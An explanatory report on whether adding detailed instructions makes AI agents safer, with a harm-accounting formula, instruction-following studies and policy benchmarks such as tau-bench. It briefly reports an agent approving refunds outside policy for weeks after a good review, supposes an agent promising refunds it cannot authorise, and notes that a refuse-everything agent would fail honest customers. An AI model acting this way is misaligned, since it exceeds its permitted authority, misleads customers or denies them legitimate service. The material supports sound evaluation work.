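# When More Detailed Instructions Make an AI System Safer: The Features of a Domain That Predict It

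## What it means for added instructions to make a system safer

Businesses control their AI systems largely through written instructions, such as policies, lists of prohibitions and job descriptions. When a system causes harm, they usually add more instructions. Whether this makes the system safer depends on the system, the instructions and the domain in which it operates. Some features of the domain make it possible to predict the result before the instructions are written.

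ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* describes an imagined case in which an AI agent reads a customer's complaint, interprets the returns policy, pays a refund and closes the case within seconds. The finance department later discovers that the purchase fell outside the refund window and that the customer never returned the item. The operator, meaning the business that runs the agent, could add a paragraph to its instructions telling it to refuse any refund requested more than 30 days after purchase and to pay nothing until the warehouse confirms the return. The agent would then probably handle the same complaint correctly, but that does not mean the new paragraph would reduce harm across all future complaints.

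### The systems and the text that governs them

A language model is a program that continues whatever text it receives, one small unit (a token) at a time. Companies then train it further for particular uses. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains that this training uses text formatted as conversations, in which the model plays only one participant, the assistant. An agent is a model that works with more autonomy and usually with tools, which are programs it can call to look up an order, send an email or pay out money. OpenAI notes that some tool calls have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse. A model can also cause losses without using tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case recounted in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot gave a customer incorrect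 information about discounted bereavement fares.

The operator controls the model mainly through the system prompt (OpenAI calls it the developer message), which is text that the operator places ahead of the conversation and the model receives with each customer's messages. Customers usually never see it. A published model specification is a document in which the company that makes the model sets out how it should behave for everyone. OpenAI's has five levels of authority (root, system, developer, user and guideline), and an instruction at a higher level overrides one at a lower level. The operator's refund rule therefore outranks a customer's plea but not OpenAI's prohibitions. OpenAI announced a new version, reorganised around five values, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the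 two versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar, so the order of authority probably still holds in outline.

Text of this kind can be used at run time or in training. At run time, the model receives it with each request, so an edit takes effect immediately, but only in that deployment. In training, the company uses the text to decide which behaviour to reinforce, and the result carries over to every product built on the model. Training is slower and shapes behaviour less exactly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why the company's models do not yet match the document: training lags behind revisions, it sometimes teaches behaviour that conflicts with them, it can't cover every rare case, and a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons. The October revision did not close the gap, according to CNA's *OpenAI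 says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Training on a rule can also change behaviour that the rule does not cover. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. Anthropic fears that a model trained to follow this rule even when it does not help the person might learn more broadly to protect itself rather than meet people's needs. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding rather than a settled result.

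From here on, *instructions* means all text meant to govern a system's behaviour, whether it is in a prompt or used in training. *Added detail* means any rules, exceptions, reasons or examples that someone adds to existing instructions.

### What counts as safer

Added instructions make a system safer if they lower the expected rate of harm across the situations that arise in use. Better behaviour on the case that prompted the change is weak evidence of this, since the operator wrote the instructions with that case in mind.

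The distinction matters because of how most prompts grow. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers begin with a short prompt, look at some outputs, and add an instruction when they see something they dislike. They see only a small sample. The chance that any one example reveals a missing requirement is the product of three probabilities: that the requirement is relevant to the example, that the model violates it, and that the developer notices. If a requirement is relevant to 20% of inputs and violated half the time, and the developer notices every violation, they have to look at about 29 examples to have a 95% chance of catching one. Rarer failures take far more examples to catch. The bad refund is one failure that someone happened to see, and the failures nobody saw count just as much towards the failure rate.

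Harm must include any harm that the new instructions cause. If they lead the system to refuse a refund to an honest customer whose faulty kettle arrived five weeks after purchase, that counts as a harm, as does paying a dishonest customer. If some harms are much worse than others, expected harm, which accounts for severity, can replace the rate of harm without changing the structure of what follows.

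### An accounting of harm

The formula in this section is a bookkeeping device made for this report. None of the cited works use it, and the numbers put into it are illustrative. It requires four ideas.

- *Coverage* (c) is the share of situations arising in use for which the instructions say what to do.
- The *compliance rate* (f) is the share of covered situations in which the system does what the text says.
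- *Rule correctness* (r) is the share of covered situations in which doing what the text says is the right thing to do.
- *Default judgment* is what the system does where the text is silent or where it does not follow the text.

Each route to an outcome has its own rate of harm: h_r when the system follows a right rule, h_w when it follows a wrong one, and h_d when it falls back on default judgment. The overall rate is then

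H = c[f(r·h_r + (1 − r)·h_w) + (1 − f)·h_d] + (1 − c)·h_d

Say that following a right rule leads to harm 1% of the time, following a wrong rule 15% of the time, and default judgment 5% of the time. Before the operator's addition, the instructions cover 60% of refund requests, the agent complies in 95% of those, and the instructions are right in 97% of them. The addition raises coverage to 80% but lowers compliance to 90%, because models follow long sets of instructions less reliably than short ones. Whether the addition makes the system safer now depends on how often the rules are right. The table shows expected harms per 1,000 requests.

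| Source of harm | Before | After, r = 0.97 | After, r = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rule followed | 5.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Wrong rule followed | 2.6 | 3.2 | 32.4 |
| Covered, but text not followed | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Text silent | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Total | 29.6 | 24.2 | 51.4 |

The rate is about 3.0% with the shorter text. It falls to about 2.4% with the longer text if both are equally accurate, but rises to about 5.1% if the longer text is right only 70% of the time. That is slightly worse than the 5% the agent would produce with no instructions. The longer text breaks even with the shorter one when it is right about 92% of the time.

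The value of 0.70 is an average over every covered situation, old and new. If the older rules had stayed at 0.97, the average would have been at least about 0.73 even if every new rule were wrong. To bring it down to 0.70, the new paragraph must also make some older rules wrong, as when a flat refusal after 30 days overrides an older exception for faulty goods. If the older rules stay intact, the threshold for the new text is easier to meet. The new text then has to be right in about 76% of the situations it newly covers, or about 71% if compliance does not slip.

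Similar failures can need different fixes. Todd's *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* recounts a CNBC report about a customer-service agent that approved refunds outside company policy for weeks because one refund had led to a good review. If the agent's instructions already contained the policy, the failure was one of compliance, and another paragraph about refunds would not have improved coverage.

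### Why a better default shrinks the gain

Collecting terms shortens the equation to H = h_d − c·f·(h_d − x), where x is the average rate of harm when the system follows the text, right or wrong. Instructions lower harm only in the share c·f of situations where they decide the outcome, and only by the difference between h_d and x. In the favourable case above, the addition removes about 5.4 harms per 1,000 requests. If the default rate of harm falls from 5% to 2% and nothing else changes, the same addition removes about 0.9, and the break-even for rule correctness rises to about 0.96. With a default of 1%, the addition slightly increases harm, because even the accurate version of the text produces harm in 1.4% of the cases where the system follows it.

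Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that their prompts leave out. They collected 60 plausible requirements across three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), wrote prompts that each stated only some of them, and checked the outputs against all of them. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, and for requirements taken from developers' existing prompts the figure was 65.2%. Much of what developers write therefore tells the model to do what it would have done anyway. Models did much worse on conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather where it matters, and met only 22.9% of these when the prompt left them out. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and its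 requirements concerned content, style and format more than harm, so its figures illustrate the mechanism but don't establish how large the effect is now.

OpenAI has retired guidance for this reason. Its specification advised earlier models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, and OpenAI reports that newer models learn to do so in training.

This has two limits. First, as OpenAI also points out, a model can only work from what it can observe in the interaction. Even a very intelligent model can't infer whether a particular shop allows 30 days or 60. Default judgment therefore stays poor on facts and choices that belong to the operator, and instructions that supply them remain useful. Second, good defaults can disappear when a model is updated. In tests by Yang and colleagues, 5.9% of requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy after an update when the prompt left them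 unstated, almost twice the share among stated ones. An instruction that looks redundant today may still protect against such losses in the next version of the model.

### Rules and standards

Added detail can take different legal forms, and lawyers have long argued over which to use. A *rule* is a directive whose content is fixed before the case arises. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which a driver breaks only if they go faster than 65, whatever the other circumstances. A *standard*, such as "take reasonable care", is a directive whose content someone works out when applying it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, put this difference in timing at the centre of the economic analysis of law.

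A detailed text need not be made of rules. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) separates how detailed a command is from when it gets its content, which is what distinguishes a rule from a standard. "No refunds after 30 days" is a rule with almost no detail. OpenAI's guidance on side effects, under which the model weighs whether an action is reversible, proportionate and likely to cause an unpleasant surprise, is a fairly detailed standard.

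An *over-inclusive* rule applies to cases outside its purpose. The 30-day limit is meant to stop abuse, but it also stops the owner of the faulty kettle. An *under-inclusive* rule misses cases within its purpose, such as the customer who wears a coat for three weeks and returns it on day 29. Over-inclusiveness lowers rule correctness. Under-inclusiveness lowers coverage if the text doesn't address the missed case, and rule correctness if the text expressly allows it. Anthropic cites both kinds of failure, unforeseen situations and rigid application, when it explains why it mostly prefers judgment to rules.

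A standard such as "Handle refunds reasonably" covers every request, but the agent still has to decide what is reasonable, so the rate of harm stays close to that of default judgment. Coverage affects that rate only to the extent that the instruction narrows the agent's decision.

### What belongs to the domain

The next table lists features of the domain, meaning the kind of work and its surroundings. Each feature affects a particular part of the accounting.

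| Feature of the domain | Terms it moves | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Writers can list situations in advance | c, r | They cover more cases and fit each rule to a known case |
| Readers agree on what a rule requires | f | The model applies the rule as its writer meant it |
| The environment is stable | r, c | Without stability, drift makes right rules wrong and brings up cases nobody wrote for |
| An adaptive adversary gains by defeating the text | c, r, h_d | Requests shift towards gaps, wrong rules and hard cases |
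| Outcomes are checkable | r | The operator can tell which rules are wrong |
| Feedback has low latency and little noise | r, c | Each revision repairs the right fault, and soon |

In the adversary's row, coverage and rule correctness can fall even though the text stays the same. Both are shares of the situations that arise, so they drop once customers learn where the refund policy has a hole and start sending requests that exploit it. The last two features work through revision, so they help a policy's tenth draft much more than its first.

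The model also affects the same terms, even when the domain stays the same. In tests by Yang and colleagues, o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, met about a fifth more of the unstated requirements than Llama 3.3 did on identical tasks and prompts. When the prompt did not ask for skimmable output, an update from one version of GPT-4o to the next made such output 48% less likely.

Other influences belong to the text, such as its length, its contradictions, and whether it consists of rules, reasons or examples. Even a well-written rule can have low correctness if it ignores how much the people it applies to differ. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style in its October 2026 revision, reasoning that the right way to respond varies with the user's language, culture and preferences.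 That variety belongs to the domain, so better drafting would not have removed it. An operator who rewrites the refund policy and changes the model in the same week will have trouble telling which change affected the rate of harm. A comparison between domains has the same weakness unless the model and the style of the text stay fixed.

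## What longer instructions cost in any domain

In the refund example, extending the policy lowered the agent's compliance rate from 95% to 90%. Those figures were illustrative, but models do tend to follow each requirement less reliably when they have to satisfy more of them at once, even when every requirement is correct and the domain is favourable. Longer instructions can also make a system slower and more expensive to run. In every domain, the benefits of added detail therefore have to outweigh these drawbacks.

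### How compliance falls as requirements accumulate

Yang and colleagues measured this drawback in the same study that tested unstated requirements. They collected candidate requirements from published prompts, from a language model's list of likely failures and from mistakes in real outputs. Human annotators kept the important ones, 20 for each task. The researchers wrote prompts containing 1, 5, 10 or 19 of these and checked the outputs with scripts or a second language model, whose verdicts matched human ones 95.6% of the time on average.

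When a prompt contained one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, the weaker of the two. Compliance fell by more than 5% for 37.5% of the requirements, and by far more for a few. GPT-4o's compliance with a request to use analogies and examples dropped by 81.3%, although nothing else in the prompt obviously conflicted with it. An operator who looked only at the average could miss a large drop in compliance with an important safety rule.

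Some requirements add to this load without changing much, because models would meet them anyway. Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether Llama 3.3 would do better if the prompt stated only some of the requirements. One program searched for the subset that, when stated, produced the highest average compliance with all the requirements, stated or not. It shortened the prompts by more than 40% and raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points. Most of that gain came from product descriptions, where compliance rose by almost 9 points, compared with about 2 for code explanations and less than 1 for travel advice. Another program rewrote the prompts using a separate score for each requirement, often merging or reordering related ones, and raised compliance by 5.8 points.

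Shortening a prompt also has risks. In the earlier results, models followed conditional requirements less reliably when the prompt left them out, and performance on unstated requirements was more likely to drop sharply after a model update. An operator who removes a rule that seems redundant needs to retest that behaviour whenever the model changes.

### How far the limit has moved

The models in that experiment date from 2024, although Yang and colleagues published the conference version in July 2026. Newer models can handle many more simple instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given 500, and models tended to follow instructions near the start more often.

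In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, repeated the test. Its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that newer models included all 500 words, so the company lengthened the list. Arize estimates that the number of instructions at which leading models start to miss some rose from 200–300 to about 2,000 within a year. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750, while GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of 5,000. This informal vendor test measured only whether particular words appeared.

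Two stricter tests, which counted an output as a success only if it met every requirement, found much lower limits. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, an unreviewed preprint, asked models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules covered features such as length, paragraph count and the closing sentence, and the rest listed words to include or avoid. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models sets of 1 to 12 requirements. These were more varied, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs.

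| Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Share of specified words included | Best model: 68% at 500 words |
| Arize | Share of specified words included | GPT-5.5: about 99% at 5,000 words |
| Eliav | Share of essays meeting every rule | Claude Sonnet 5: 93.8% at 10 rules, 75.0% at 20, 23.8% at 40, none at 80 |
| Vasileva | Share of outputs meeting every requirement | GPT-5.5: below 50% from 7 requirements; 12 of 15 models: below 50% at 3 or fewer |

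GPT-5.5 can include thousands of words and still fail at seven requirements partly because the measures differ. If a model follows each of 100 rules 99% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all 100 only about 37% of the time. Vasileva found that failures were in fact nearly independent. The chance of meeting any single requirement also declined as others were added. Averaged across the 15 models, it was close to

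72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

where k is the number of requirements. Each additional requirement therefore lowered the average chance of meeting any one of them by about 8%, in addition to being one more thing that could go wrong.

Eliav's results suggest the same double effect. If failures were independent and all rules equally hard, Sonnet 5 would have followed each rule about 99.4% of the time with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. Some of this decline may come from the task, since a short essay has limited room for required words.

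The kind of requirement matters too. Vasileva found that compliance fell about twice as much per added requirement for requirements on an output's structure as for those on its wording. It fell fastest for requirements the model had to keep track of while writing. Asking the model to plan first did not raise the number of requirements it could meet, and allowing it to correct itself or make five attempts added only one or two. In *SciIF* (2026), which tested scientific answers, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also complied less often as the number of requirements rose from two to five. For nearly all models in that study, compliance fell steeply even when the answers remained about as correct.

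Most refund requests involve only part of a policy. A claim for a faulty kettle might involve four rules, covering the return window, the exception for faults, confirmation from the warehouse and the method of payment. If the agent follows each rule 99% of the time and failures are independent, it follows all four in about 96% of cases. If a longer policy lowers the rate for each rule to 98%, the agent follows all four in about 92% of cases. An operator should therefore count how many rules apply to the same case as well as how many the policy contains. All of these tests predate GPT-6 and use artificial writing tasks, so the exact limits they found are a poor guide to how many rules a refund agent can handle today.

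### Instruction files for coding agents

Software development provides a more realistic test. Many projects contain a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that describes the project and its conventions, and a coding agent reads it before starting work. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents with and without such files on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own files.

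Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Neither change was statistically significant, but the files raised costs by 20% and 23%. The developers' own files raised costs by up to 19% and success by 2.4 points. That gain was also not significant, but the developers' files performed significantly better than the model-written ones.

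Agents followed the instruction files, but the extra work rarely turned a failure into a success. They used uv, a tool for managing software packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and almost never when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more of the project when they had instruction files. GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens when it had a model-written file.

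*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar result with newer models in 288 runs. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with the full file in its prompt. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. The study had at most 17 tasks per agent, and Khatri calculated that it would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Its inspection of near misses is more useful. In those runs, the agents had made design or implementation mistakes that the project's file could not have corrected.

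One file did state that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, which Claude would have been slow to discover on its own. With this file in its prompt, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its working time fell by about a quarter. Khatri found this pattern only after looking at the results, and it is based on five tasks. Still, it fits the earlier point that instructions are most useful when they supply something the model cannot easily work out.

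These studies measured whether the code passed its tests, not whether it caused harm. A rule against deleting customer data could prevent a serious loss without changing the success rate. The results show that general guidance can cost money without improving the work, but not that safety rules are useless.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) separated the effect of length from that of content by testing one trivial rule, which told Claude Code to put a particular comment on the first line of every function (a self-contained block of code) it wrote or changed. The agent never did this without the instruction. With Sonnet 4.6, compliance was 60.0% when the configuration file had 25 lines, 65.2% at 100, 67.7% at 250 and 64.0% at 500. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The rule's position in the file and the number of files had no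 detectable effect either.

This seems to conflict with the tests of simultaneous instructions, but McMillan's extra lines mostly described other aspects of a project and probably added few requirements for the line where the comment belonged. Adding background may therefore reduce compliance less than adding requirements that apply to the same action. Even with the 25-line file, the agent left out the comment in 40% of functions, so a short file doesn't guarantee compliance. Wording might matter more than length. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) reports that writing the same policy in a different style changed how often agents complied.

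### How compliance changes during a session

McMillan's largest effect appeared within sessions, where each additional function the agent wrote lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average. If that rate were constant, an agent that complied 70% of the time at one point would comply about 57% of the time ten functions later.

Much of the decline occurred in the first three or four functions, and its size depended on the task. When the agent built a page of charts, the odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function. When it restructured an existing menu, they fell by 4.5%, and when it added a login system, they showed no detectable overall trend. For one type of file in the charts task, compliance fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards.

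McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, so it needs an independent test. The same downward trend also appeared in a second project and with Opus 4.6. If it also holds outside coding, an operator who tests a refund agent on single requests could overestimate how well it follows the policy near the end of a long session. Starting a new session for each customer might help, but McMillan did not test that.

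### Where more text improved results

Added instructions often do what their writers want. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) examined revisions to skills, which are files of instructions that agents load for particular kinds of work. Deleting a rule reduced compliance with it by 27 to 33 percentage points on each of eight small or open models, and adding a rule raised compliance by somewhat more. Repetition that looks useless to an editor may sometimes help too. Deleting a duplicate lowered compliance by 12 points, though this comes from an exploratory analysis of 27 cases.

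The revised files helped less under conditions closer to an agent's real work. In short prompts, they raised compliance with the new rules by 37 to 42 points. When the prompt also contained a coding agent's usual instructions, tool descriptions and an earlier exchange, the gain was 7 to 28 points. These figures measure compliance only with the rule that changed, so compliance with the other rules could have fallen.

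Examples can also help. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), all 23 checking models caught a larger share of violations when examples were added to the policy definitions, with gains of 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 21 of them raised fewer false alarms. A checker has a narrower job than the agent it supervises, and examples can make its decision clearer without adding another requirement.

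More capable models should benefit from added text more often, because their compliance falls less as requirements accumulate. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o's compliance fell less than Llama 3.3's, and Vasileva found that the fall per added requirement ranged from about 2% for Opus 4.7 to 28% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But more capable models also need less help, because they would meet more of the requirements by default.

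### Neglect, conflict and displaced judgment

Longer instructions can cause harm in three ways, and each calls for a different repair. The simplest is *neglect*, where the model fails to act on a requirement it could have met. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an agent that was meant to help people reflect and was instructed not to praise them. Under the stronger of two wordings, it still praised them in 52% of its turns. Rules about length and giving advice, where compliance is easy to count, did change its behaviour, but an instruction included in only one version of the prompt had no effect. Adding more text about a neglected rule may not help. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* cites an evaluation in which four models never followed project rules that required them to reject a contribution, even when the prompt contained the exact rule.

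Requirements *conflict* when no output can satisfy them all. Yang and colleagues found that making product descriptions easy to skim clashed with some of their other formatting requirements. Conflicts can multiply because each new requirement can clash with any existing one. Vasileva drew requirements at random and discarded the impossible sets, which removed about 32% of the sets of four and 98% of the sets of twelve. Four requirements form 6 pairs, while twelve form 66. If each pair had an independent 6% chance of clashing, about the same shares would be impossible. Rules in a refund policy should clash much less often than random restrictions on letters and sentence lengths, but the number of pairs grows in the same way.

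Compliance with a rule can hold steady even when another instruction contradicts it. In McMillan's experiment, a second file told the agent not to put such comments inside functions, yet the agent followed the original rule 64.1% of the time, compared with 63.7% without the contradiction. It broke the second file's rule instead, which an operator who measured only compliance with the original rule would have missed.

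*Displaced judgment* occurs when added text leads a model away from something it would have done well without it. The evidence for this in coding is limited. On one of Khatri's tasks, Claude succeeded in two of three attempts without project guidance, one of three with the full file, and none of three when it could consult a larger set of notes. Nine attempts are too few to establish a general effect, and Khatri does not claim one. Narrow instructions that weaken a model's detection of phishing, discussed later under evasion, are a clearer example.

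Even a modest effect like this could cancel the benefit of a good rule. In the earlier formula, the rate of harm under default judgment stayed at 5% when the refund policy grew. After the addition, 28% of requests still depended on that judgment, because the policy did not cover them or the agent did not follow it. If the longer policy made the agent treat the listed cases as the only ones that mattered, and its rate of harm on the 28% rose to 7%, there would be 5.6 more harms per 1,000 requests, slightly more than the 5.4 that the accurate version of the policy had prevented.

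## How policy following by AI agents is tested

Most of the tests described so far gave a model a list of requirements for a single piece of writing or code. A refund agent's job is harder because it has to question the customer, look up the facts, work out which rules apply and take actions that change the company's records. Policy-following benchmarks imitate this kind of work with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, so that researchers can compare models.

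### How τ-bench works

Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, released τ-bench in 2024. The benchmark covers two domains, an online shop and an airline. Each has a written policy, a database of customers and their orders or bookings, and tools the agent can call to read or change the database. A second language model plays the customer, using a private description of who the customer is and what they want.

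In one airline task, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the agent can't change her booking, she wants it to cancel and rebook. The policy forbids changing a basic economy ticket, or cancelling it more than 24 hours after booking. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket booked 21 hours ago. It should refuse the change but cancel the ticket and book a new one. An agent that got the ticket type or the time wrong would break a rule or turn away a customer with a valid request.

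When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. As Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain in *τ²-Bench*, the program can also check whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required. This makes grading easy and consistent, but it misses some failures. If the agent promises a refund it has no authority to give and then doesn't pay it, the database looks the same as if the agent had never made the promise.

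A benchmark like this mainly measures the compliance rate from the earlier accounting of harm. The policy defines the right answer, so rule correctness is 100% by construction. A high score shows that an agent can apply a policy, but not that the policy is good.

### Success on every attempt

An agent that handles a request correctly once may fail the next time. Models usually generate text with some randomness, and a small difference early in a conversation can lead to a different action later. τ-bench therefore introduced *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all k independent attempts.

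If the agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, pass^k is p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k. Testers don't know p, so they run the task n times and count the successes, c. They could estimate pass^k as (c/n)^k, but that is too high on average, because raising a number to a power exaggerates lucky results more than unlucky ones. The benchmark uses this estimate instead:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

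Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only successes. Any group of k attempts has a p^k chance of containing only successes, so the share of groups that do equals p^k on average. With six successes in eight attempts, the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%, whereas (6/8)^4 is about 32%. The benchmark then averages the estimates across tasks.

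Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt has a pass^4 of about 66% and a pass^8 of about 43%. Pass^k suits safety testing because a single failure can cause harm. If the agent refuses a forbidden refund 90% of the time, a dishonest customer who asks four times has a 34% chance of getting it. The more common measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so the same agent would score 99.99% with four attempts.

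Pass^k also distinguishes two kinds of unreliability. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both average 90% on a single attempt, but the first scores 66% on pass^4 and the second scores 90%. The second agent always fails on the same tasks, so a tester can find those failures and perhaps write a rule for them. The first agent can already do every task, so a missing rule is less likely to explain its failures.

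*Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, shows that the choice of measure can change which model scores higher. In one setting, a Gemini model and an Opus model each attempted 25 tasks eight times. Gemini succeeded at least once on 19 tasks and Opus on 17, so Gemini did better on pass@8. But Opus succeeded all eight times on six tasks and Gemini on none, so Opus scored 24% on pass^8 and Gemini 0%. *Bank-World* also cautions that pass^k is a true probability only if the attempts are independent and conditions stay the same. A dishonest customer who learns from each refusal would break that assumption.

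### From τ-bench to τ³-bench

In the original test, only the agent could use tools. Barres and colleagues added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too. To fix a phone with no mobile data, the agent may have to ask the customer to check the status bar and turn off airplane mode. A program combines small faults into larger problems to produce 2,285 possible tasks. The standard test uses 114 of them.

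GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. Telecom scores rose by about 18 points for GPT-4.1 and about 25 points for o4-mini, a reasoning model, when the agent received a summary of the problem and controlled the customer's tools itself. Much of the difficulty therefore came from having to guide another person through the steps, and a longer policy may do little to fix that.

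The simulated customer can also cause a task to fail, for instance by asking for something that contradicts its own goal. Human reviewers found customer errors serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom conversations. If these errors occurred independently at the airline rate, even a perfect agent would pass all four attempts only about 57% of the time. The telecom customer was more reliable because its tools limited what it could do.

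Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline test, part of a public leaderboard for AI agents, warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems and offers a cleaned version with the other 26. An agent that followed the policy would have failed some of the removed tasks, because the answer key required it to cancel a flight that the policy did not allow it to cancel, or to issue a compensation certificate when the policy's conditions had not been met.

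The latest release, τ³-bench, repairs many of these faults. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training models, the release contains more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, notes that the release left the telecom tasks unchanged and added banking and voice conversations. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in four domains. Airline and retail scores from before the fixes are not directly comparable with scores from after them.

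### Current scores

Several websites collect published scores. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists three models at about 99%. The highest score on AnotherWrapper's *tau2-bench Airline* was 76.5% in August 2026. The highest score on its *tau-bench Retail* was 91.9%, though that figure may come from the original test. Wizwand's *Agentic Reasoning on TauBench V2* covers three openly available models. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* includes the results that the German company Aleph Alpha reported for its model Kolibri-1 in October 2026.

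| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 91.9% | 99.3% | AnotherWrapper, LLM Stats |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | 76.5% | – | 99.3% | AnotherWrapper, LLM Stats |
| Kolibri-1 | 76.7% | 69.9% | 94.7% | LLM Reference |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 66.0% | 62.6% | 95.0% | Wizwand |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2% | 67.8% | 66.0% | Wizwand |

Telecom was the hardest domain for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The best models now score near the maximum on it but can still improve on airline. The new banking domain is even harder, and Kolibri-1 scored only 38.1% on it.

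These scores are for single attempts, and the test settings, which vary by source, can affect them greatly. LLM Stats lists GPT-5.4 at 98.9% on telecom, but Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, measured the same model at 38.4%. The cause of the gap is unclear. Possible explanations include differences in how much the model reasoned before acting, which model played the customer and which version of the policy the agent received.

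Kang and colleagues tested a proposed checker, but the next table shows only their results for GPT-5.4 without it, since checking outcomes is discussed later. They ran every task four times and separated tasks in which the agent had to avoid a forbidden change from tasks in which it had to complete a permitted one. Each cell shows success on a single attempt, followed by success on all four.

| Domain | All tasks | Avoid a forbidden change | Complete a permitted change |
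|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% / 46.0% | 86.5% / 75.0% | 43.3% / 19.2% |
| Retail | 80.0% / 59.6% | 92.9% / 85.7% | 79.2% / 57.9% |
| Telecom | 38.4% / 19.3% | 72.1% / 44.2% | 18.0% / 4.2% |

The overall score doesn't show how often the agent does something it shouldn't. In the airline domain, GPT-5.4 failed 36% of attempts overall but only 13.5% of those in which it had to avoid a forbidden change. The column for forbidden changes isn't enough by itself either, because an agent that refused every request would score perfectly on it while failing every honest customer. The retail figure in that column comes from only seven tasks.

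GPT-5.4 was reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. If it had a 64% chance of success on every airline task, it would pass all four attempts on only 17% of them, but it did so on 46%. SEATauBench measures consistency by dividing the score for repeated attempts by the score for one attempt. By that measure, GPT-5.4 scored about 0.72 in airline, 0.75 in retail and 0.50 in telecom.

### Tests of procedure, conversation and different customers

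Other benchmarks test parts of policy following that the τ-bench family mostly leaves out. JourneyBench, introduced in *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), tests whether an agent follows a procedure in the right order. A loan procedure might require the agent to verify identity, check credit, assess finances and assess risk before deciding. An agent could skip the risk assessment and still reach the correct decision, so checking only the final result would miss the error.

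The researchers represent each procedure as a graph, in which every point is a task and every arrow shows which task comes next under which condition. A program traces the possible paths and turns them into 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. Some conversations include a tool that fails or a customer who leaves out necessary information. If the agent omits a tool call, makes an extra one or makes one in the wrong place, it scores zero for that conversation. Otherwise, its score is the share of details it entered correctly.

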